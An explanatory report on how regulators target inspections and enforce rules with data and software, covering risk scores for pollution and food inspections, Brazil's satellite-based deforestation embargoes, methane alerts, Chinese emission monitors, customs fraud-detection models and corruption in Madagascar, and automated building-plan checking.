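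Frequent inspections may not backfire everywhere, because a factory cannot hide an unguarded machine the way a vendor can hide goods in a cool box. But any agency that uses scores risks becoming predictable, since a firm that knows what raises its score also knows roughly when to expect a visit. Random inspections make visits harder to predict and also help with missing data. Chile eventually chose to expand a consumer information campaign, which had been almost as cost-effective as the inspections and gave vendors no schedule to learn.

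US cities seem to respond similarly to air monitoring. Some monitors run only every sixth day, on a schedule known in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), Eric Zou used satellite data to show that the air in monitored areas was worse on days when the monitors were off. The difference was greatest when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard.

### Self-reported pollution data

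Many US plants that discharge into rivers measure their own pollution and report it, usually every month. Benami, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance*, studied an EPA initiative that aimed to halve the rate of significant noncompliance between 2019 and 2022. Of the plants that counted towards this goal and were in significant noncompliance in 2018, 53% had simply failed to file reports. If those plants were otherwise clean, EPA could have met its goal without reducing pollution.

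A plant can also hide an excess by not reporting it, since regulators need the report to establish the violation. Benami and colleagues note that many people believe missing reports tend to mask such problems. An agency cannot tell from the missing reports alone how often this happens, and a small operator may just be disorganised. But the agency should still treat a missing report as a warning sign, because a model that fills the gap with a zero would rank the plant as clean. To look for falsified numbers, an agency can take its own samples at randomly chosen plants and check whether reported values cluster suspiciously just below the legal limit.

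### Which communities a risk score favours

Benami and colleagues then simulated two ways of choosing 1,392 plants for EPA's attention. One model predicted whether a plant would be in significant noncompliance, and the other predicted how far it would exceed its limits. Both models used the same data, and about half of the plants they selected were the same.

| | Predicts noncompliance | Predicts size of excess |
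|---|---|---|
| Selected plants in noncompliance | 97% | 87% |
| Average excess, combined measure | 116 | 210 |
| Average minority share of nearby population | 16.7% | 19% |

The first model suits EPA's goal better, because every plant that returns to compliance counts equally towards it. But that model selects plants that exceed their limits by much less. Among individually permitted plants with serious nitrogen violations, one plant accounted for 40% of the sum of all the plants' percentage excesses, while the less polluting half accounted for under 2%. The difference in minority share is statistically significant but modest, and nearby incomes were about the same. The stronger argument for the second model is that it finds more pollution, although the percentage above a limit is only a rough measure of harm.

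EPA's choice of which plants to count may matter more. The goal covered only plants with individual permits. It left out about 37,800 general permits, which states issue under standard terms for similar dischargers. Some states use general permits for sewage works that would need individual permits in other states. The average minority share was 24% near plants with general permits and about 19% near the others. A model cannot correct for this exclusion if the plants are not on its list.

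### Whether human targeting is any fairer

Defenders of risk scores reply that inspectors have always had habits and prejudices, and that a model at least leaves a record others can examine. Ho (2017), in *Equity in the Bureaucracy*, supports the first point, arguing that ordinary enforcement has pervasive but often unrecognised effects on equity.

The evidence on accuracy from Boston and the EPA also favours the models. In Chicago, the gap between a 2.5% and a 41% violation rate existed long before anyone built a model, and researchers noticed its effect on scheduling partly because the city had published the model's code.

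However, the reply fails in Chicago on fairness between neighbourhoods. Under the inspectors' own schedule, all nine regions had detection times close to the city average. The model turned differences in strictness into differences in waiting time. The old schedule also left records, since Singh and colleagues could reconstruct it from the inspection dates.

But Chicago tests the model mostly against a routine in which every restaurant gets its turn, which can easily treat restaurants evenly. Inspectors who choose freely, as in Boston, may be less fair than either the model or the routine. To test this, an agency could have inspectors and a model each draw up a list from the same sites, then inspect a random sample from each list and from the sites on neither. It would also need to assign inspectors at random, so that a strict inspector doesn't make one list look better.

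## Finding environmental violations from satellites and sensors

A satellite photographs every farm in a region, including those no inspector has ever visited, so it can fill some of the gaps in inspection records. The images can show a violation or a trace of one, such as bare ground where forest stood a month earlier, whereas a risk score like EPA's for hazardous waste sites only predicts violations. The agency can use an image as a lead for an inspector or act on it directly, as Brazil now does.

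### From an image to a sanction

Software or an analyst compares a new image with older ones and outlines the area that has changed. The agency checks this outline, called a polygon, against a map of properties and a register of permits. If no permit covers the change, a person may verify the finding before the agency sends an inspector or a letter, or imposes a penalty.

Satellites detect large clearings more easily than small ones. Brazil's official deforestation estimates include only clearings of at least 6.25 hectares, according to Silva (2022). That is about 70 pixels in a Landsat satellite image, where each pixel is 30 metres wide. Removing a few valuable trees may hardly alter one pixel.

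Clouds also hide the ground from ordinary cameras. If each pass has a chance *c* of a clear view, the chance of at least one clear view in *n* passes is

P = 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ

If each pass had a hypothetical 20% chance of a clear view, a satellite that returned every five days would have a 74% chance of seeing a given place within a month. One that returned only twice a month would have a 36% chance. The real odds are worse in the rainy season, when clouds persist for weeks. Radar satellites see through clouds, but their images are harder to interpret.

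Ownership records can be a bigger obstacle than the images, because an agency may locate a clearing precisely by satellite and still not know who is responsible for it. Brazil's rural environmental register, the CAR, relies on landholders' own declarations. The government is trying to link it to the official land registries, but more than 96% of the registry records it received were incomplete, according to a technical note for the Supreme Court cited by Climate Policy Initiative (2026).

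### Brazil's deforestation alerts

Brazil's space research institute, INPE, has run a rapid alert system called DETER since 2004. It now issues alerts daily, and field teams from the federal environmental agency, Ibama, use them as leads to decide where to go, according to Correio Braziliense (2026).

The effect of the alerts is hard to measure because inspectors go where deforestation is worst. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019) therefore compared how much forest municipalities lost after cloudier and clearer years, controlling for rain and temperature. When clouds hide more of a municipality from DETER, fewer inspectors arrive and they issue fewer fines. The version published in 2023, *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, concluded that enforcement curbed deforestation.

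An earlier version estimated that increasing enforcement by half cuts a municipality's deforestation by about 25%. Climate Policy Initiative's *How better monitoring and law enforcement saved 60000 km2 of the Amazon* estimates the total effect from 2007 to 2011 at 60,000 km2, which is more than the area people cleared in those years. This total is less certain than the basic finding because it estimates what would have happened with no fines at all, whereas clouds only made enforcement somewhat weaker or stronger. The method also assumes that, after controlling for weather, clouds affect clearing only through enforcement.

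From August 2025 to July 2026, the area under DETER alerts in the Amazon was the smallest since the current series began in 2016, according to Brasil de Fato's *Com menor nível de alertas de desmatamento na Amazônia, ambientalistas defendem fiscalização* (2026). Many alerts still lead to no action. A study reported by Brasil de Fato found that the state of Mato Grosso had acted on almost six times as many alerts as the federal government, yet no one faced consequences for about half of the illegal clearing there.

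### Embargoes without a field visit

An embargo prohibits the use of illegally cleared land, and farmers may not sell what they produce on it. In late 2022, most embargoes still followed an in-person inspection, according to IHU (2022). A 2024 decree allowed Ibama to embargo many polygons in a single act.

Ministério do Meio Ambiente e Mudança do Clima's *Ofício nº 32/2026/MMA* (2026), a reply to a Senate committee, includes a technical note in which Ibama explains the procedure. Ibama starts with PRODES, INPE's annual deforestation map, which specialists draw by examining satellite images. It removes clearings that have a permit, matches the rest to properties in the CAR and groups them by municipality. It then publishes the embargo as an edict in the official gazette. By December 2025 these edicts covered 3,830 properties:

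| State | Properties | Area embargoed (hectares) | Average per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pará | 1,636 | 27,245 | 16.7 |
| Acre | 1,033 | 11,947 | 11.6 |
| Rondônia | 819 | 13,420 | 16.4 |
| Amazonas | 314 | 4,978 | 15.9 |
| Mato Grosso | 28 | 278 | 9.9 |

Ibama says an embargo is a precaution, since any fine comes later in a separate case against an individual. But the embargo takes effect immediately and, according to the technical note, can affect a farmer's access to credit, so for the farmer it works much like a sanction. The law does limit the embargo to the cleared area and exempts subsistence farming and unrelated activities, as Ibama (2025) pointed out in a presentation to the lower house.

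Specialists draw the PRODES map by eye, so a person has looked at each clearing. However, their task is to map deforestation, and the technical note describes no review of each property before the embargo takes effect. Ibama considers a farm's circumstances when the farmer asks it to lift the embargo or when it prepares a fine.

The note defends the map's accuracy by citing a study of Mato Grosso in 2014, which found that 94.5% of the classifications were correct. It also gives error rates of 7% for omissions and 1.5% for false inclusions. If 1.5% of mapped clearings are false, about 57 of the 3,830 properties would have an embargo without any deforestation. The number of wrong embargoes could be higher, because these rates do not cover missing permits or wrong property boundaries. Ibama also argues that the edicts affect less than 0.5% of registered properties in Pará, but that share is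 unrelated to whether the embargoes were correct.

Two of Ibama's reasons for not notifying farmers beforehand also have weaknesses. The first is that the occupants are often unknown, which is when Brazilian law allows notice by edict. But Ibama has already matched the clearings to the CAR, which names the person who declared each property. Although that name may be wrong, a letter would cost little. The second is that waiting would let people remove timber and establish pasture. This is a strong argument when a daily alert detects clearing in progress, but these embargoes rely on an annual map, so much of this may already have happened.

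### The fight over remote embargoes

Landholders challenged the embargoes in the federal courts, and several judges suspended them. By then the government had a court-approved target of 300,000 hectares under embargo in 2025, according to the Supremo Tribunal Federal's *Arguição de Descumprimento de Preceito Fundamental 743*. In October 2025 the Supreme Court halted 22 of these cases (its list of 23 repeats one), and in November it clarified that the lower courts' rulings in them had no effect for the time being. Ibama could continue as long as the people affected could defend themselves, if necessary after the embargo. The order applies until the court decides otherwise or rules in a related case, so it did not finally settle whether the edicts are lawful.

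On 20 May 2026, the lower house of Brazil's Congress passed a bill that would prevent Ibama, the federal environmental agency, from embargoing land on satellite evidence alone. At a Senate hearing, a senator had complained that more than 4,000 properties were embargoed "by satellite photo". The bill's sponsor, Lucio Mosquini, argues that farmers should be able to respond to an alert before they lose the use of their land. According to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2564, de 2025* (2025), the bill was with the rapporteur of the Senate's constitution and justice committee on 18 August 2026.

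According to Mongabay's *Brazil Congress passes bill to bar use of Amazon deforestation satellite tool* (2026), an Ibama director said the bill could jeopardise about 70% of the agency's actions in the Amazon. Brazil has about 1,250 agents for a forest roughly the size of Western Europe, and in March 2025 about 30 people ambushed five of them. Ibama issued 3,520 embargoes for deforestation in the first nine months of 2025, but that count does not separate remote embargoes from those that followed a visit.

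Ibama embargoed 20,331 km² between 2023 and August 2026, according to Governo Federal (2026), and the collective edicts in the table cover less than 3% of that area. The director's 70% is a share of actions rather than area, and presumably includes remote embargoes on individual properties.

Marina Silva, a former environment minister, compared the bill to requiring a police officer to hand over every speed camera fine in person. The comparison is fair about the visit, since an inspector on site may learn little that the image did not show. But a polygon is harder to link to one person than a number plate is to its registered keeper, because the land may have overlapping claims or none. Drivers can also normally contest a fine before paying it. A short notice period, with an exception for clearing in progress, would address much of Mosquini's objection without requiring a site visit.

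It is even harder to establish who is responsible for a fire. A satellite can show that a field burned, but the fire may have started on a neighbour's land. *Áreas queimadas na Amazônia serão embargadas para evitar uso econômico* (Nascimento, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the environment minister, João Paulo Capobianco, said Ibama and its sister agency ICMBio were embargoing all areas of the Amazon that criminals had burned. The aim is to stop land grabbers from profiting.

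Farmers also ignore embargoes. In an earlier study cited by Silva, 70% of 144 embargoed areas were still used as pasture or cropland, and forest was regrowing on only 30%. Satellites can detect continued use too, so Ibama could check old embargoes as cheaply as it issues new ones.

### Livestock farms in the United States

US regulators lack a complete list of large livestock farms, whose manure can pollute rivers. In 2019 Cassandra Handan-Nader and Daniel Ho of Stanford University trained a neural network to recognise the long barns of poultry farms in aerial photographs of North Carolina. The network found 15% more farms than environmental groups had found by searching the state by eye. The researchers estimated that it could locate 95% of large farms with less than a tenth of the labour of a manual search.

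These detections are at most leads to investigate, because a farm missing from North Carolina's records may be legal. The state does not require most poultry farms that handle dry manure to register.

*Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, the Wisconsin field study, describes the same problem with a tool for finding manure on winter fields in satellite images. The state agency and an environmental group both sent people to check its detections in February and March 2023 and found it about equally accurate. The environmental group found the tool more useful because the agency had no use for cases in which the farm needed no permit or had spread the manure just before the restricted period began.

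### Notices to European farmers and homeowners

Since 2023, EU countries have had to use satellite images to monitor every plot for which a farmer claims a subsidy. If a meadow does not appear in the images to have been mown as the rules require, the paying agency can send the farmer a warning. The farmer can reply with a geotagged photograph or correct the claim. If the issue remains unresolved, the agency can reduce the payment.

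France gives a better idea of the error rate, though its system used aerial photographs and enforced property tax rather than environmental rules. By August 2022, its tax authority had used image recognition to find 20,356 undeclared swimming pools in nine départements, worth about €10 million in tax. Earlier that year, French media had reported an error rate of about 30%, with the software mistaking solar panels and other objects for pools. Tax officials check the detections before billing owners, so most of these errors should not lead to a wrong bill.

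### Methane alerts

Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared sunlight, so satellites can detect large leaks from oil and gas sites. Instruments that cover the whole world daily have pixels several kilometres wide and detect only very large plumes. Others can trace a leak of around 100 kg an hour to a single facility but have to be pointed at it.

The UN Environment Programme sends methane alerts to governments and companies after its analysts have checked the satellite images. In *An Eye on Methane* (2025), it reported more than 3,500 alerts about sites in 33 countries. Recipients had responded to 12%, up from 1% a year earlier, but a response does not mean that anyone repaired the leak. The low response rate makes it impossible to say how many alerts were wrong, because the operator usually has to confirm the source.

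The alerts carry no penalty, and the law does little to change that. In 2024 EPA adopted a programme that would let approved outside groups report leaks of at least 100 kg an hour and give operators five days to start investigating, but in 2025 it postponed the programme until January 2027. The EU's methane regulation, in force since August 2024, requires oil and gas operators in the EU to look for leaks and repair them. It also requires the European Commission to set up a satellite monitoring tool and a rapid reaction mechanism during 2026. For leaks outside the EU, the mechanism relies mainly on contacting the country concerned.

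### Emission monitors in China

A continuous emission monitor sits in a factory's chimney or discharge pipe and sends readings to the regulator, usually every hour. Clouds don't affect the readings, and the regulator knows who owns the factory, but the instrument is on the factory's premises, where the owner could tamper with it.

In China these readings can lead directly to a sanction. Since January 2020, a waste incinerator has counted as in violation if its own monitor shows a daily average above the limit, with exceptions for periods such as start-ups and breakdowns. In other industries, officials have often not used the readings. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which volunteers complained about firms whose published data showed violations. Public complaints on social media cut later violations by 62%, and private complaints had a smaller effect. Regulators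 already had the same data, so having it had not been enough to make them act.

Stricter enforcement gives firms more reason to tamper with the readings. They can feed clean air into the sampling tube or change the instrument's settings. After inspectors caught four steel mills in Tangshan falsifying data in 2021, courts gave 47 people prison sentences of six to 18 months.

Satellites can help uncover such fraud. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared monitor readings from Chinese coal power plants with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide before and after a stricter limit took effect in 2014. Reported emissions fell, and the satellite data broadly matched this drop except in the regions with the toughest new limits. This suggests that some plants there faked their improvement, although satellite measurements are too coarse to prove it for any one plant.

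Local officials have had similar incentives with city air monitors. Greenstone and colleagues found in 2022 that reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35% when China automated these monitors and sent their data straight to the national government. Somebody had apparently been changing the numbers in China, whereas in US cities the air itself was dirtier on unmonitored days.

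## Selecting shipments for customs inspection

Customs services start from the importer's declaration, which lists the goods and their value, weight and origin. These entries determine the duty, so an importer can pay less by understating the price, naming a false country of origin or choosing the wrong product code. For example, an importer who declares a television as a computer monitor may escape a duty of 8%.

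Customs services began using software to choose what to inspect before most other inspectorates did. They receive far more declarations than their staff could read, and goods that wait in a port cost their owners money. Declarations are also easy for computers to process because they have standard fields and internationally agreed product codes. In the early 1980s, the United Nations began developing ASYCUDA, a customs system that more than 100 countries now use.

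### Channels, risk profiles and advance data

The software typically assigns each declaration to one of three channels. In the first, customs releases the goods without a check. In the second, an officer examines the documents, and in the third, an officer inspects the goods. Madagascar calls these the blue, yellow and red channels.

Customs offices may select shipments by a fixed rule, such as opening every shipment of a restricted chemical. A risk profile combines several warning signs, such as a product that importers often undervalue, a particular country of origin and a firm with no import record. A machine-learning model is trained to find such combinations from the results of past inspections. Brazil and South Korea have built systems of this kind, but many customs offices in developing countries still relied on rules and expert knowledge, according to *Knowledge Sharing via Domain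 Adaptation in Customs Fraud Detection* (2022).

Staff do not always follow the software. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit body, reported in 2021 that national customs services overrode between 2% and 60% of the controls their systems had selected. An override can be sensible when the system selects more shipments than officers can handle, but a corrupt officer can also use one to let a shipment through unchecked. In 2017 the Court had recommended that a superior approve overrides of a particular risk filter.

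Customs can also assess cargo before it arrives. Since the early 2000s, the United States has required sea carriers to send cargo details 24 hours before loading at a foreign port. Its Automated Targeting System compares these details with rules and intelligence, and officers can order a carrier not to load a container. The EU has phased in a similar scheme, Import Control System 2, since 2021. The European Conservative's *Brussels Admits Major Failures in EU Import Controls* noted that the scheme requires advance declarations even for low-value shipments. Both schemes mainly serve security. Vague descriptions of goods make it harder for the software to identify risky shipments.

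### DATE, a model for undervalued imports

*DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) describes a model developed with the World Customs Organization and Nigeria's customs service. The data were 1.9 million Nigerian import records from 2013 to 2017. Nigeria inspected nearly every shipment in those years, so the data largely avoid the problem of selective labels, although they omit undeclared smuggled goods.

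The inputs include the importer, the broker, the customs office, the country of origin, the product code, and the declared quantity, weight, value and tax. The researchers added ratios such as value per kilogram and marked the 10% of importers with the highest past fraud rates.

DATE first builds 100 small decision trees. Each path through a tree is a rule, such as "weight above 100 kg and quantity above 5". A neural network then learns how much each rule matters for a given importer and product. It predicts the probability of fraud and the extra revenue an inspection would raise, and customs can rank shipments by either.

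The researchers tested the model on 276,440 declarations from 2017, of which 2.24% were fraudulent. "Revenue found" is the share of the extra revenue that inspecting every declaration would have raised.

| Ranking by | Precision, top 1% | Revenue found, top 1% | Revenue found, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared value | 2.8% | 15.2% | 35.0% |
| Importer's past fraud rate | 11.4% | 4.4% | 13.2% |
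| Ordinary tree model | 90.0% | 24.6% | 57.2% |
| DATE, probability of fraud | 92.7% | 45.0% | 84.4% |
| DATE, expected revenue | 82.3% | 49.3% | 84.6% |

The paper's summary gives a precision of 92.7% and a revenue share of 49.3%, but these come from different rankings, so an agency would have to choose between them. The ordinary tree model was already almost as precise as DATE, whose main advantage is finding the frauds that cost the state the most.

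These results are less certain because, for fraudulent shipments, the customs service could supply only the values its officers had corrected after inspection. A model would not have these corrected values in real use. When the researchers multiplied them by about 0.6 to imitate the original declarations, precision in the top 1% stayed above 92%, while the revenue found in the top 5% fell to about 77%. But multiplying value and tax by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged, so the data may still have reflected the corrections.

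The World Customs Organization offers its members DATE, a neural network model, in *WCO BACUDA experts develop and share a neural network model*. When DATE's developers piloted it in a live setting, they found that changes in trade could make it perform much worse.

### Reserving inspections for uncertain shipments

Kim, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection*, studied how to select shipments for inspection, using several years of records from three unnamed African countries that inspected nearly all shipments. In their simulation, customs starts by inspecting every shipment and cuts the share by ten percentage points a week until it reaches 10%. A model selects the shipments to inspect and trains every week on the results of those inspections.

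The simulation compared using DATE to choose all the inspections with using it to choose 90% and selecting the rest at random. At the end, the mixed strategy had found 61.5% of the achievable revenue in country M, compared with 59.6% for DATE alone, and 84.0% in country N, compared with 83.2%. In country T, DATE's performance repeatedly collapsed when it was used alone, while the mixed strategy remained stable.

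The mixed strategy raised about three times as much revenue as DATE alone, although both inspected 410,949 items. DATE alone chose items from only 1,392 importers. With the mixed strategy, exploratory inspections reached 8,744 importers, and the model then found suspicious items from 7,944. One importer had filed 59 declarations over two and a half years, eight of them fraudulent, before an exploratory inspection caught a fraud. The updated model then detected later frauds by the same importer.

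The immediate cost of exploration depends on the share of shipments that customs inspects. In the Nigerian test, ranking shipments by probability of fraud put 84.4% of the revenue in the top 5% and 89.0% in the top 10%. At a 10% inspection rate, using the lowest-ranked tenth of inspections for exploration would therefore cost about one percentage point of revenue or less. At a 1% rate, where each inspection is worth more, it would cost roughly two to four and a half points. A service that inspects very few shipments has the most to learn from exploration but also loses the largest share of revenue by doing it.

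Using every inspection for exploration would be a mistake, because even the best such strategy found only 52% of the achievable revenue in country N. The best share of inspections to use for exploration varied by country and was about 30% in country T. Choosing a varied set of shipments that the model was unsure about, instead of random ones, raised revenue there by a further 1.6%. Kim, Mai and colleagues still advise customs services to begin with random checks, which are simpler.

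*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to inspect some shipments with lower predicted risk. It shows that a model may never learn the true pattern of fraud if inspectors always choose the most likely cases. Inspectors can instead select shipments at random, with probability proportional to predicted risk. This still favours suspicious shipments, and because each shipment's chance of selection is known, analysts can use inverse-probability weighting to correct for the uneven sampling.

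### How officials in Madagascar chose the inspector

Even a good risk score achieves little if the importer's side can choose the inspector. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues uncovered such a scheme in Toamasina, Madagascar's main port (*Corruption in Customs*, 2021). Customs provided 48% of the country's tax revenue, and about 16 inspectors in Toamasina collected most of that share.

A broker files each declaration for the importer. ASYCUDA was supposed to assign it to the active inspector with the fewest pending cases, which made the assignment random apart from differences in inspectors' speed. The port manager could reassign cases, for instance when an inspector was ill. The inspector could change the recommended channel and decided whether to raise the declared value or report fraud.

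The researchers compared two shares for every pair of broker and inspector in each half-year:

excess = share of the broker's declarations that the inspector handled − share of all declarations that the inspector handled

An average broker filed 173 declarations in half a year. If an inspector handled 6% of the port's declarations, random assignment would give that inspector about ten of the broker's. The probability of getting 20 or more by chance would be less than 1%. Before the reform, about 10% of all declarations involved a broker and an inspector who were paired far too often for chance to explain.

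These declarations had higher tax rates, higher risk scores and suspiciously low declared prices, so they should have received more scrutiny. Instead, inspectors cleared them faster, reported fraud less often and raised their values less. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for inspectors' workloads, their familiarity with a broker and declarations filed at night. The researchers concluded that brokers were probably bribing IT staff or the port manager to get their preferred inspector. Unlike the prosecutors in Chicago's camera case, they did not observe any payments.

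Without the scheme, the suspicious declarations would have yielded an estimated 26% more tax, and the port's total revenue would have been 3% higher. Both figures depend on estimates of the goods' true value and exclude corrupt deals between people the system had paired at random. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses. They would have been hard to spot from their results, because inspectors in the scheme received the most valuable declarations and so collected more tax per case than honest colleagues.

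After seeing the early findings, the head of customs suspended the head of the IT department and took action against several inspectors. In November 2017, customs handed the random assignment to GasyNet, an outside company. The excess pairings then almost disappeared, which is the best evidence that somebody had been manipulating the system.

About four months later, the pairings returned. IT staff had found a way to switch off the automatic message that notified GasyNet of new declarations. They withheld 1,275 of 17,736 declarations (7.2%), though some of these probably belonged to uninvolved brokers who filed while the message was off. Excess pairings were associated with lenient treatment only among the withheld declarations. The estimated loss was 2.6% of revenue, almost as much as before.

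GasyNet could identify the missing cases by comparing the declarations it had assigned with those customs had cleared. The manipulation was discovered about a year after the reform began, and better IT infrastructure eventually ended it. Any agency that relies on random assignment could make the same comparison every day, as long as the people who run the system do not control both lists.

In a randomised trial in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that giving inspectors better information helped curb fraud, but that corruption seemed to reduce the effect.

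### How many declarations nobody checks

Customs services rarely publish the share of declarations that software releases without a person looking at them. The European Commission reports that about 95% of EU import declarations clear within an hour, but an officer can check documents in that time. Control rates are more informative:

| Place and year | Share checked | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
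| EU country with the lowest rate, audit of 2021 | Under 1% of import declarations | More than 99% released without a control |
| EU country with the highest rate, audit of 2021 | Over 60% of import declarations | Fewer than 40% released without a control |
| United States, mid-2010s | About 5% of sea containers scanned for images or opened | Officers may have checked documents for others |
| Nigeria, 2013–2017 | Nearly 100% of shipments | Almost none released without a check |

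The European Court of Auditors' range for the EU is the best evidence on declarations, but it is at least five years old. It may also slightly overstate how many declarations no person saw, since an officer who overrides a control may have looked at the declaration first. Some EU countries did not run automated risk analysis on every declaration, so they released some goods that neither a risk model nor an officer had assessed.

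More recent EU data cover only checks on whether products meet safety and other standards. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs*, customs carried out 387,588 of these checks in 2025, or 65 per million items, down from 203 per million in 2022. The number of checks had risen from 305,143 in 2022, according to The Brussels Times' *Only 82 per million products entering EU are checked for compliance*. But imports grew faster, from 1.5 billion to nearly six billion items, mostly because of cheap online purchases.

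Customs rejected 58,391 of the items it checked in 2025, or 15%. If 1% of all imported items broke the rules, customs would have stopped only about one in 1,000 of those. The true share of items that break the rules may be much higher. The European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026) reports that more than half of 20,000 toys and small electronic goods failed checks in a special campaign. That campaign covered particular kinds of products, so its failure rate does not apply to all parcels.

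### Cheap parcels and the EU reform

Since 1 July 2026, the EU has charged a flat €3 duty on goods in parcels worth up to €150. By September the number of low-value parcels had halved, according to Euronews' *EU halves cheap parcel influx in bid to rein in Chinese e-commerce* (2026). If that lasts and customs makes as many product checks as in 2025, the rate of checks will rise to about 120 to 130 per million items, still well below the 2022 rate. Some sellers may have switched to bulk shipments to European warehouses, which would reduce the number of parcels but not the quantity of goods.

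A wider customs reform took effect in September 2026. It creates an EU Customs Authority in Lille and will gradually replace national systems with a shared data hub, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point* (2026). EU-wide risk management could reduce the differences between countries. Some reject fewer than 0.1 items per million, according to Agence Europe's *European customs overwhelmed by unprecedented influx of small non-compliant parcels*.

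The reform also treats online platforms as the importers of what they sell to EU customers. They will have to supply data, pay the duty and ensure that products comply with EU law. Serious violations can cost them up to 6% of the value of their previous year's imports, according to *EU targets non-EU platforms with strict customs reforms and penalties overhaul* (The Brussels Times, 2026). A separate handling fee on small parcels was due by 1 November.

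Making platforms responsible could matter more for inspections than the duty does. Customs is unlikely to find most of the parcels that break the rules one by one, but it could inspect a random sample from each large platform. By inspecting 3,000 parcels from a platform, it could estimate that platform's violation rate to within about two percentage points.

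## Checking building plans and issuing permits automatically

A mistake in an approved building plan may stay in the building for decades, whereas a customs service that wrongly releases one shipment can still stop the importer's next one. Governments and vendors use "digital permitting" to mean three things. With online filing, applicants upload documents that officials review as before. With automatic checking, software compares the plans with the rules and reports the result. With automatic issue, the applicant receives a permit without any official having considered the application.

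| Place | Online filing | Automatic checking | Automatic issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Yes | 47 checks on building models | No |
| Singapore | Yes | Selected clauses | No |
| Los Angeles, fire rebuilds | Yes | Zoning and parts of the building code | No |
| US rooftop solar (SolarAPP+) | Yes | Electrical, structural and fire rules | Yes |

Many European countries have only the first, while Finland and Estonia are ahead with partly automated checks, according to BUILD UP's *How to automate building permitting with BIM?* (2025).

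### From a clause to a test

Automatic checking works best with a building information model (BIM), a three-dimensional digital model in which every wall, door and room is an object with recorded properties. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (Shi, Dang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into four stages: turning the rule into a test, preparing the building model, running the test and reporting the results.

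Suppose a fire code says that nobody may have to walk more than 40 metres to the nearest exit. (The rule and the building are invented.) The test is

max over *p* of [min over *e* of d(*p*, *e*)] ≤ 40 m

where *p* is any point on the floor, *e* is an exit and d is the shortest walking route between them. The software removes walls and fixed obstacles from the floor area and divides the rest into small cells. It then works outwards from the exits, recording the distance to each cell, and compares the largest distance with the limit.

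An office is 30 metres long and 20 metres wide, with its only exit in the south-west corner. An internal wall runs north for 15 metres from the middle of the south side. A check that measures straight-line distance would pass the plan, because no point in the room is more than 36.1 metres from the exit. But a person in the south-east corner has to walk 21.2 metres to the end of the wall and another 21.2 metres to the exit, a total of 42.4 metres, so the plan fails.

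The result also depends on how the designer labelled the objects. If the door is not marked as a fire exit, the software finds no way out and reports a violation that doesn't exist. If the designer drew the wall as furniture, which the check ignores, the plan passes when it should fail. A good checker therefore reports "pass", "fail" or "cannot determine" for each clause and leaves the undetermined ones to an official. In the presentation *From Documents to Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), Raitviir, Tallinn's head of digital construction, considers missed violations much more dangerous than false alarms and blames them mostly on missing data.

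A clause that requires "adequate" ventilation gives the software nothing to measure. The authority could substitute a minimum window area, but it would then reject some unusual designs with adequate ventilation and accept some ordinary ones without it. *Lost in Regulations* (Peet, Pikas and Ruus, 2025) found that generally worded law and subjective, inconsistent decisions were among the main problems with building permits in Estonia.

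Vancouver's zoning by-law, quoted in *Housing Potential Common Data Model and City Digital Twin* (2026), says that "outright" uses of land "will be issued a permit" if they meet the other provisions. "Conditional" uses need the approval of the director of planning, who considers submissions from property owners and tenants, among other things. Software could decide many of the outright cases, but somebody has to weigh the submissions in a conditional case.

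### Singapore and Estonia

Singapore began working on automatic plan checking in the 1990s and introduced a system called e-PlanCheck in the early 2000s. The system read building models, but most designers still worked with two-dimensional drawings, and it never became the normal way to get a permit.

Singapore's new submission platform, CORENET X, makes digital building models compulsory. An early circular required all new projects to use the platform from April 2025 and left the automatic checker to "later phases". The Building and Construction Authority's *Circular for Updates to CORENET X Implementation Plan* then moved the start to October 2025 and limited the first step to projects of at least 30,000 square metres. The authority planned to add all other new projects a year later, but the government has since scaled this back.

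The checker is also limited in scope. BCA's *Technological Enablers* describes it as a tool for straightforward requirements, such as geometric ones. According to CORENET X's *Model Checker*, the early version covers selected clauses and finds problems such as low headroom or undersized bicycle parking spaces. Designers run it before they submit their plans.

Estonia has had fully online building permits since 2016 and national checks on building models since 2024. Raitviir describes three kinds of check:

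- Simple checks compare a recorded area, height or width with a limit.
- Connectivity checks trace routes through the building, for example to find out whether a lift serves every flat.
- Voxel checks divide the space into small cubes and look for obstacles, such as a beam too low over a staircase.

All 78 Estonian municipalities can use the system, but by May 2026 it had led to only four permits, with about five more in process. Even if all four were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. Estonia has shown that a national system can work technically, but four permits are too few to show how reliable it is. Peet and colleagues still described the country's ordinary permit process as fragmented and centred on documents.

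### Los Angeles after the 2025 fires

The Eaton and Palisades fires destroyed thousands of homes in and around Los Angeles in January 2025. California then helped the city and county introduce software from the Australian company Archistar. Owners use it to check their plans before applying for a permit, according to Cal OES's *Governor Newsom announces launch of new AI tool*. The county opened its pilot that July for single-family homes in two areas (LA County, 2025).

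LA County's *Rebuilding Together Using AI-Assisted Plan Check* (2026) describes a tool that reads ordinary PDF drawings, so owners don't need a digital building model. For a like-for-like rebuild, it checks whether the new house's height or footprint exceeds the lost house's by more than 10%. To check against the building code, it measures rooms and ceilings and matches windows in the elevations to rooms on the floor plan. The owner attaches the results for each clause to the application. The tool can't yet check structural calculations, energy documents or mechanical, electrical and plumbing plans, and county staff still review the application.

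The check isn't fully automatic either. Gordon (2025), writing for Archistar, said the company's Los Angeles team reviewed every plan. That may be why LA County warns that results can take up to ten business days. The county also tells users they are helping to train the model.

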